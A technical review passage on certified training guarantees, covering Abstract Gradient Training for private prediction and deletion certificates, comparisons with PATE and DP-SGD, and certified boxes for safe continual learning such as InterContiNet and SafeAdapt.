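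### Blobs, retinal scans and film reviews

Wicker and colleagues tested private prediction on three tasks with two classes each, and Sosnin and colleagues later repeated them with different settings.

The simplest task used a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to classify "blobs", 3,000 artificial points from two round clusters. Near the boundary between the classes, the bound on the smooth sensitivity stayed close to the global sensitivity of 1, so certificates did not help there. The bound fell exponentially with distance from the boundary, and most test points were far enough away to benefit. In the repeat, the owner's side of the calculation covered every budget from 1 to 100, which avoids the problem of skipped budgets.

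Sosnin and colleagues also mapped the bounds for a linear classifier on the half-moons dataset, with ε = 2 and budgets from 1 to 15. They report bounds several orders of magnitude below the global sensitivity. At these settings, the formula in their paper can give bounds at most 150 times smaller than the global sensitivity, while the doubled exponent could make them up to 22,000 times smaller, so the maps may use the doubled exponent.

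For the retinal scans, Wicker and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on drusen scans, much as in the poisoning experiments. They treated the pretraining data as public, so the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. For small budgets, well over 90% of the predictions on drusen scans were certifiably stable. Accuracy fell quickly towards 50% as ε decreased when noise was scaled to the global sensitivity, but it stayed high at values of ε up to ten times smaller when noise was scaled to the certified bounds.

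The third task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, turned each of 40,000 reviews into a list of 768 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons learned to classify these lists. The network was nearly 80% accurate, and some of its predictions had certificates for budgets of up to 50.

AGT tracked only the small network. GPT-2 stayed fixed, and Wicker and colleagues assumed that its training data were public and did not include the reviews. If the data did include one of the reviews, the guarantee would not cover that review's influence through GPT-2. The certificates apply only to the classifier on top of GPT-2, although the introduction to their preprint lists large language models among the models tested.

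### Clipping and training time

Stronger clipping made more predictions certifiable but made the model less accurate. After fine-tuning, accuracy on drusen scans ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending heavily on the clipping level. These accuracies cover only one kind of abnormal scan, so they do not measure how often the model misjudged healthy ones.

Longer training involves a similar trade-off. Before the first step, the parameter region is a single point, so every prediction is stable, but the film-review classifier was no better than chance. Its accuracy rose during training, while fewer predictions could be certified because each step can widen the parameter intervals but never narrow them. Wicker and colleagues suggest stopping early to get stronger guarantees.

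The repeat of the film-review experiment used much less training. The first version made 50 passes through the data in batches of 20,000, with κ = 0.1. The second made three passes in batches of 100,000, with κ = 0.02. That batch size is larger than the number of reviews, so each step presumably used all of them. With the listed learning rates, no parameter could move more than 0.009 from its starting value over the three steps. Such small changes can still alter a prediction a lot when they add up over 768 inputs, but these settings would limit a model that had much to learn.

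The credit-default test was more extreme because the four-layer network needed batches of a million records, so its single pass through the data took at most six steps. Wicker and colleagues set aside the effect of such large batches on performance, and acknowledge that networks of this type perform well below the best entries on this task. They report no accuracy for private answers, so the test shows how the bounds scale but not whether the resulting model is useful.

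### A single model as the baseline

All the private-accuracy results above compare AGT with a single model plus Laplace noise scaled to the global sensitivity, which is a weaker baseline than necessary. An owner who publishes only "yes" or "no" can get the same privacy guarantee by flipping the answer with probability $1/(1+e^{\epsilon})$. This method flips 1% of answers at ε = 4.6, compared with ε = 7.8 for Laplace noise. When AGT is compared with random flipping instead, its advantage in the example with 48 certified substitutions shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of six.

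Each value of ε also covers only one answer, so these accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those for DP-SGD at the same ε.

A more demanding baseline is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* describes training many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and using their combined answers to train a student model. The data owner can also add noise to the teachers' votes and publish the result without training a student.

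One record can change only one teacher's vote, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the number of "yes" votes is enough for ε-differential privacy. If 200 of 250 teachers vote "yes" and ε = 0.1, the noise overturns the majority with a probability of 0.03%. A single model would need a certificate for about 710 substitutions to do as well. However, each teacher learns from only a small part of the data. If 250 teachers shared the film-review dataset, each would train on 160 reviews.

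Neither the preprint by Wicker and colleagues nor the later paper by Sosnin and colleagues gives results for PATE or DP-SGD on these tasks. The abstract of Wicker and colleagues' 2025 ICML version mentions only a comparison with methods based on global sensitivity. Sosnin and colleagues cite *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* as evidence that private prediction has tended to give a worse balance of privacy and accuracy than private training.

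### Comparison with PATE

Ghitu and Wicker made the missing comparisons in September 2026, but on other tasks. They tested private prediction of numbers on 40,000 points scattered around a straight line and on the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 records for predicting house values from eight features. Their version of PATE averages the teachers' predictions.

On the straight-line task, PATE and AGT were almost equally accurate in most settings. On the housing data, a single model with AGT had 4.5 times less error than the global-sensitivity baseline at ε = 1 under pure differential privacy. With a failure probability of $\delta=10^{-5}$, its mean squared error was more than 30 times lower than the baseline's. But PATE did better than the single model in both cases.

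Ordinary PATE was the most accurate method under pure privacy. When the failure probability was allowed, PATE with AGT bounds for each teacher was the most accurate, and its mean squared error was within 0.06 of the non-private value of 0.94 for ε of 2 or more. The paper's introduction appears to say that AGT beats PATE by several orders of magnitude, but these results contradict that and suggest that AGT is more useful as an addition to an ensemble.

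Part of AGT's disadvantage under pure privacy comes from the Cauchy noise. The average size of Cauchy noise is infinite, so a few huge values can dominate the average error, even over the 200 noise draws used in these experiments. An owner who knows the plausible range of house prices could cut off noisy predictions outside that range without weakening privacy.

Tighter regions also lowered the bound on the smooth sensitivity. On the straight-line task, solving a mixed-integer program over 16 training steps instead of using plain intervals reduced the bound from about 0.25 to 0.015, and errors fell by a factor of four to six. On the housing data, with 330 training steps at every batch size, the bound peaked near 6 for batches of 250 and near 0.4 for batches of 4,000, and was close to zero when each batch contained all 16,512 training records.

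### Comparison with DP-SGD

To compare with DP-SGD, Ghitu and Wicker used Abstract Gradient Sampling (AGS), which adds noise to the trained parameters so that the owner can publish the model. AGS can also add noise during training. Each time it does, the parameter region shrinks back to a single point, because the noisy parameters already have a privacy guarantee. But each addition of noise uses part of the privacy budget, and in the main comparisons AGS adds noise only once, at the end of training.

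The models were very small. One classified the first five MNIST digits with 45 parameters, using 28,596 private images reduced to eight features each. Another classified film reviews with nine parameters, using 20,000 private reviews, each represented by eight features from a fixed text encoder.

A version of DP-SGD tuned for accuracy was the most accurate method in every setup, and it matched the accuracy of a non-private model at ε = 1. Under pure differential privacy, AGS needed ε = 15 on the digit dataset and ε = 5 on the review dataset to match the non-private model. AGS was more accurate than PATE at ε = 2 and above, except on the digit dataset under pure differential privacy.

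AGS also beat DP-SGD in some tests where both used the same batch size, learning rate and other settings. However, those tests calculated DP-SGD's privacy loss by adding up the losses from all its steps. With exact accounting and a small failure probability, DP-SGD with the same settings also matched the non-private model at ε = 1, so the advantage for AGS depended largely on the cruder accounting used for DP-SGD.

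AGS had its clearest wins on the blobs dataset with 200 training points, where a solver could compute exact regions. When a small failure probability was allowed, AGS outperformed both PATE and the matched DP-SGD baseline from ε = 5, and its lead exceeded 20 percentage points at ε = 20. However, ε = 20 is a very weak guarantee because it allows one record to change a probability by a factor of 485 million.

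A hybrid of the two methods did better at larger scale. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a text encoder with DP-SGD, put an AGS classifier on top, and tested it on classifying sentences as positive or negative. Its accuracy came within four percentage points of the 94.3% achieved without privacy. Fine-tuning everything with DP-SGD was better in most settings, but the hybrid did better with only 10,000 training sentences.

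AGS also takes more computation, because it needs an AGT run for each budget. Ghitu and Wicker estimate the increase at an order of magnitude, even with fewer than ten budgets.

### What audits can measure

A privacy proof gives an upper bound on how much an algorithm can leak, and an audit gives a lower bound by attacking the algorithm. For example, if an attacker detects a record in 50% of the cases where it is present and reports it in 10% of the cases where it is absent, then ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6, when δ = 0.

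In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues developed the first framework for auditing private prediction. They tested four methods (PATE, CaPC, PromptPATE and Private-kNN) against attackers with different abilities to poison the training data and choose queries. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the audits indicate that the privacy analyses of such methods are not tight, meaning that the attacks extracted less information than the proofs allow.

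A gap like this can mean that the proof overestimates the privacy loss or that a better attack exists. AGT was not among the four methods. Auditing it could be especially informative when the owner skips budgets, because the privacy loss can then exceed the stated ε. The auditor would need to find a pair of neighbouring datasets on either side of a jump in the noise, since attacks on typical data would probably miss the jump.

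### Predictions that survive deletion

For data deletion, AGT uses the removal rule to check whether a prediction would stay the same if the owner retrained the model without up to n records. The bounds are tighter than for privacy because no unknown records replace the deleted ones.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples and κ = 1. For one parameter, half the gradients are 0.1 and half are −0.1, so the average is 0. Replacing ten examples can raise the average to 0.011, because each new gradient can be as high as 1. Deleting ten can raise it to only 0.001.

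Wicker and colleagues found that the size of this advantage varied by dataset. For the retinal scans, deletion certificates covered budgets up to five times larger than privacy certificates did. For film reviews, deletion certificates covered a similar share of predictions at budgets about twice as large as privacy certificates did, and they also weakened with longer training. On the blobs dataset, most points had deletion certificates for any budget below 150.

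### Keeping a sharded system online

Such certificates could help systems that delete data by retraining. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues developed one such system, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which splits the data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A deletion request then affects only one model, which goes offline for partial retraining while the others keep making predictions.

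Many simultaneous requests could take the whole system offline. If each request affects one of 100 models at random, it takes about 520 requests on average to affect every model. With AGT, a model with pending deletions could keep giving any answer that is certified not to change because of them. If each model could tolerate ten deletions, an attacker would need about 2,100 requests on average to exceed every model's limit.

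Wicker and colleagues write that the number of requests needed rises from the order of $d\log d$ to the order of $nd\log(nd)$ for $d$ models with a budget of $n$ each. This suggests a 15-fold increase in the example, but the actual increase is about fourfold. The formula is a valid upper bound but overstates the benefit because later requests keep adding to every model's count at once.

Wicker and colleagues propose this use but do not test it. SISA models learn from small parts of the data, while AGT works best with large batches. If the 40,000 film reviews were split evenly among 100 models, each would have 400, and deleting ten from one model's share would remove 2.5% of its data. The certificate also assumes that retraining keeps the original starting point and batches, so SISA would have to keep them too when it retrains.

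Sosnin and colleagues write that if every query has a certificate, the system may be able to stay online "with no risk to user data privacy" while deletions are pending. This claim is too strong if attackers can see anything beyond the certified answers. In practice, some queries will have no certificate, and refusing to answer them could reveal which predictions depend on the deleted records.

### Why this is not unlearning

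Machine unlearning normally means changing the model itself. Exact unlearning must produce the same model as retraining without the deleted records. In approximate unlearning, the probability of producing any given set of models must be close to its probability under retraining, within a limit like the one in differential privacy.

A deletion certificate meets neither standard, as Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge. The owner keeps the old model, which was trained on the deleted records. With a fixed seed, training on the full data always gives the same parameters, while retraining without the records generally gives different ones. When they differ, the stored model has probability 1 under training on the full data and 0 under retraining, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of approximate unlearning.

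Sosnin and colleagues point out that most certified unlearning methods limit the distance between models, which does not directly show whether the models' predictions agree. AGT instead certifies the predictions themselves. This guarantee is useful while an owner waits to retrain, but anyone who obtains the stored model may still be able to extract information about the deleted records.

The certificate also covers only the predicted class. If the old model gives a review an 81% chance of being positive and a retrained model would give 79%, both predict "positive", but publishing the percentage would still reveal some information about the deleted data.

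## Regions fixed before the new data arrive

Owners also retrain models to improve them or adapt them to new conditions. A network that passed its checks may fail them after an update. Pham and Sun (2024) warn in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* that retraining is likely to break verified correctness. Repeating the checks can take considerable resources, and the original test data may no longer be available.

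AGT bounds the parameters that a training run could end with. An owner can also first certify a region of parameters in which every model meets a requirement, then force all later training to stay inside it. The guarantee then holds whatever the new data contain, even if an attacker wrote all of them, so it doesn't require a perturbation model or budget.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain (LID). Let $\phi(\theta,x,y)$ measure how badly a model does on one example, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. An LID is a connected set $T$ that contains the trained parameters $\theta$ and satisfies

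$$\mathbb E\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta\qquad\text{for every }\theta'\in T.$$

The average is over the inputs the model was originally trained for. With $\delta=0.1$, every model in $T$ is at least 90% accurate on the original task.

An AGT region must enclose every model that training could produce, so a smaller region gives stronger guarantees. For an LID, which must contain only acceptable models, a larger region is better because it leaves more room for learning. The single point $\theta$ is a valid LID if the trained model meets the requirement, but it allows no updates.

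If the LID is a box, staying inside it is easy. After each training step, any parameter outside its limits moves back to the nearest one:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\min\big(\max(\theta_i,\theta_{L,i}),\,\theta_{U,i}\big).$$

This is called projection. The result lies in the box no matter how training produced $\theta$, so the owner can change the seed, the data order, the learning rate or the whole algorithm. Projecting once at the end is enough for the guarantee, but projecting after every step allows the owner to search for a good model inside the box during training.

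In the toy problem with $f(x,\theta)=\theta x$ and the points (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 4), the best fit is $\theta=1.5$, with a mean squared error of 0.625. If the owner requires an error of at most 1.25 on these points, the models that qualify are exactly those with $\theta$ between 1 and 2. If new data would later move $\theta$ to 5, projection stops it at 2.

### Searching for the largest box

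Finding the largest LID of any shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box $T(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ denotes the box's limits. Interval bound propagation gives an upper bound $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ on each example's score over the whole box. For accuracy, an example counts as correct only if its prediction is certified correct over the whole box.

The search maximises the size of the box while keeping the average of these bounds at or below $\delta$. It combines the two aims in a Lagrangian, with a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ that acts as a price for breaking the requirement:

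$$L(\alpha,\lambda)=|T(\alpha)|+\lambda\Big(\delta-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{\text{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i\big)\Big).$$

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It raises $\lambda$ if the average is above $\delta$ and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero. Then it moves the limits of the box in the direction that increases $L$, keeping the original parameters inside. The box grows while $\lambda$ is low and shrinks when it is high. The paper prints both updates with the opposite signs.

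These steps need gradients, but accuracy changes in jumps. The search therefore uses "soft accuracy", the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The resulting box may still slightly violate the accuracy requirement, so a final check bounds the real accuracy over the whole box. Because soundness depends only on this check, a poor search may return a smaller box than necessary but won't lead to a false guarantee.

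Interval bounds also make the certified region smaller than necessary. In the toy problem, the error on (1, 1) is largest at the top of the interval and the error on (1, 2) is largest at the bottom, but the bound counts both maxima together. For a box from $1.5-r$ to $1.5+r$, it gives an error of $2.5(0.5+r)^2$, which reaches 1.25 at $r\approx0.21$. The certified box is therefore [1.29, 1.71], less than half as wide as the exact interval.

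A larger box is not always more useful. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that worked best for the next task had appeared early in the search. Later iterations seemed to widen the limits on parameters that hardly affected the output, while the parameters that mattered most stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop the search early and save several boxes from it. During later training, they can project the parameters onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

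### From test points to future inputs

The final check uses a limited number of examples, but the requirement covers every input from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the choice of $N$ test points, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

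For 1,000 test points and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{2.996/2000}\approx0.039$. An owner who wants to promise 90% accuracy must therefore certify 93.9% on the test points. With 10,000 points, the margin falls to 0.012.

The paper states this correction for a single updated model, but the guarantee has to cover every model in the box. Interval bounds allow this by giving each example one worst-case score for the whole box. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of these scores, and no model in the box can do worse than that average.

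The margin for sampling error is valid only if the box does not depend on the test points used for the final check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for data held out from training, but their pseudocode uses the training dataset for the box search. A guarantee that covers several saved boxes also needs a larger margin. The Split-MNIST settings save a box every 20 iterations for 200 iterations, and covering all ten boxes at 95% confidence requires a margin of 0.051 with 1,000 points.

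### InterContiNet

An earlier paper, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), trained networks inside certified boxes to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each parameter an interval. For each new task, it first trains the centres of the intervals, then sets the intervals as wide as the previous box allows and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the ordinary accuracy. In one example, the model was 95.3% accurate on its first task and the share was 95%, so later training could not push accuracy on that task below 90.5%.

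In InterContiNet, each box lies inside the previous one, so the earlier guarantees remain valid. For regions of arbitrary shape, even finding the overlap between tasks is NP-hard, but the overlap of two boxes is another box. The guarantees cover only the training data and include no correction for new inputs.

Wołczyk and colleagues split MNIST and CIFAR-10 each into five two-class tasks. They compared InterContiNet with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important parameters, and learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. The table shows the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training.

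| Dataset and question | Plain training | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, which of two known digits? | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, odd or even? | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, which of ten digits? | 19.0% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, which of two known classes? | 64.7% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, first or second class of a pair? | 69.2% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
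| CIFAR-10, which of ten classes? | 15.6% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% |

The CIFAR-10 guarantees were very weak. Wołczyk and colleagues set the guaranteed share of the original accuracy to 10%, so a model with 95% accuracy on a task could fall to 9.5% without breaking the guarantee, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that InterContiNet looks for any valid box rather than a large one, and that its intervals easily collapse. They also describe it as numerically unstable, citing learning rates for the interval widths that ranged from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$.

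### Split-MNIST, Split-CIFAR-10 and text embeddings

For their own Split-MNIST test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. All the methods did well when the model was given the pair of digits to choose between. On the harder versions, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but the LID method stayed competitive with the methods that give no guarantee. It also retained the first task better on the odd-or-even version.

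How much the model could learn depended heavily on which parameters were free to change. In a two-task test where the input did not indicate which pair a digit came from, an ordinary LID allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. This was partly because the first task had left the model very confident in its first two classes, so the parameters had to change a lot before it would predict any others. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task, and searching for a box over the rest, raised the accuracy to 39%.

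A small sample from the second task helped much more. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used it to estimate which weights that task would need and froze 82.5% of the network's weights, which raised accuracy to 73%. When they froze 95%, accuracy fell to 7% or less. Even the best settings had standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points. The sample only guides the search, so poisoning it could make the box less useful but could not invalidate the final check.

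Keeping some old data also helps, because the owner can compute a new box around the latest parameters. With 15,000 stored examples, the method did better on the ten-digit version than A-GEM, a standard method that also reuses old data. But each recomputation uses only 200 examples per task, which would give a Hoeffding margin of 0.087.

Learning two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 to compute its box. Plain training took 16 seconds. Computing the box accounts for slightly less than half of the 27 seconds added to plain training, although the paper attributes most of the extra time to it.

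For Split-CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used four tasks, each pairing an animal with a vehicle. According to the appendix, the box covered only a small classifier on top of a ResNet-18. InterContiNet adapted poorly on this benchmark. When old data were available, the LID method recomputed its box whenever accuracy on the new task was below a target of 55% to 75%, depending on the version. These targets are modest for image classification with a pretrained network.

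The text experiments covered even less of the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained one linear layer to detect hate speech from the fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) of five language models. They certified its accuracy on one dataset and then fine-tuned it on five others. For a single linear layer with fixed inputs, interval bounds are exact for each example, so this test avoids the loose bounds that depth causes.

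The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original data, and accuracy on the new data sometimes matched or beat that of a reference model trained with EWC. The reference model used only one of the five embedding models, so part of the advantage may come from better embeddings. A similar experiment adapted a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. The guarantees were again useful, and accuracy was close to EWC's.

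### SafeAdapt

In April 2026, Anisimov and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a network (the policy) learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. Their method, SafeAdapt, needs a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The policy's most likely action must be safe in every state where an unsafe action exists. SafeAdapt checks all these states, so it needs no correction for sampling, but this works only if there are finitely many states and actions.

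The search uses the total probability of the safe actions. If $m$ actions are safe and their total probability is above $m/(1+m)$, the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions out of four, for example, a total above 75% means that at least one safe action has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe one has less than 25%. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a safe action can be the most likely one even when the total is much lower.

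Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect the safe apples and avoid the poisoned ones. The team trained a policy on one layout, adapted it to another and tested it on both. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| World and method | Old layout: critical states with a safe choice | Old layout: safe episodes | Old layout: reward | New layout: reward |
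|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, no constraint | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, no constraint | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt kept every critical state safe without losing any reward on the new layouts. Frozen Lake is the easier case because the policy's input marks the current layout, so the policy can learn separate behaviour for each. On a larger, eight-by-eight lake, SafeAdapt's reward on the new layout fell to 0.88, while both other methods reached 1.00. But without a constraint, only 49% of the critical states on the old layout stayed safe.

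*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, presents a method meant to preserve the policy's behaviour on the old task. In Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, it was the only adaptation method tested that preserved this behaviour both provably and in practice.

### What the requirement leaves open

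An LID gives no guarantee about the new task. In the toy problem, $\theta$ stays at 2 or less even if the new data require $\theta=5$. The SafeAdapt theorem likewise does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can reach the new goal.

The guarantee also covers only the property specified in the requirement. SafeAdapt requires the policy to stay safe on the old layout, but not to succeed there. In one of the ten Frozen Lake runs, the adapted policy stayed safe on the old layout but no longer reached the goal. In Poisoned Apple, the reward on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same reward as with no constraint.

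As with AGT, requiring 90% accuracy on clean inputs does not rule out a backdoor planted by poisoning. The attacker could also choose which 10% of the clean inputs the model gets wrong. The owner can add particular predictions or expected triggers to the requirement, but each addition can shrink the box.

The starting model has to meet the requirement with some margin. Anisimov and colleagues gave their policies extra safety training before computing the boxes. If the original training data contained a backdoor that the requirement does not cover, the LID does not protect against it.

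Network depth also limits the method. Uncertainty in an early layer passes through every later layer, so the search tends to give early layers very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of deep networks to end up effectively frozen, with most of the freedom to learn in the last few layers.

Finally, someone has to keep the parameters inside the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune its model while guaranteeing that the model keeps certain behaviour. The company can easily check a customer's version by comparing each parameter with its limits. But if customers can download the weights, nothing stops them from training outside the box.

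### Compared with following the training run

Unlike an LID, AGT can give guarantees about what the model learns from the new data, as it did in the retinal experiment. An LID allows for entirely malicious data, so it cannot guarantee that the model learns anything useful. AGT's region also works for any property the owner thinks of later, whereas an LID is built around one requirement.

In return, an LID avoids most of AGT's assumptions. The certificate does not depend on how many examples an attacker controls or on how later training works. Its bounds do not loosen as training continues, because the box stays the same size. The owner computes the LID once and can use it for any number of updates, while AGT needs a new calculation for each training run and each budget.

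Both methods can produce stable predictions, but with different consequences for privacy. If every model in an LID gives the same answer to a query, and the owner chose the box without looking at the new data, that answer reveals nothing about any of the new records. Training on the new data also cannot improve that answer, however informative the data are. AGT certifies stability only when at most n records change, so the model can still learn from the rest.

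In principle, an owner could use both the LID and AGT. If training projects onto the box after every step, AGT can clip its limits to the box. The region remains valid because projection never reverses the order of two values, so a parameter between its AGT limits is still between them after all three are projected. The LID would protect the old requirement against any new data and keep the AGT region from growing beyond the box, while AGT could still certify what the model learned if at most n of the new examples were bad.
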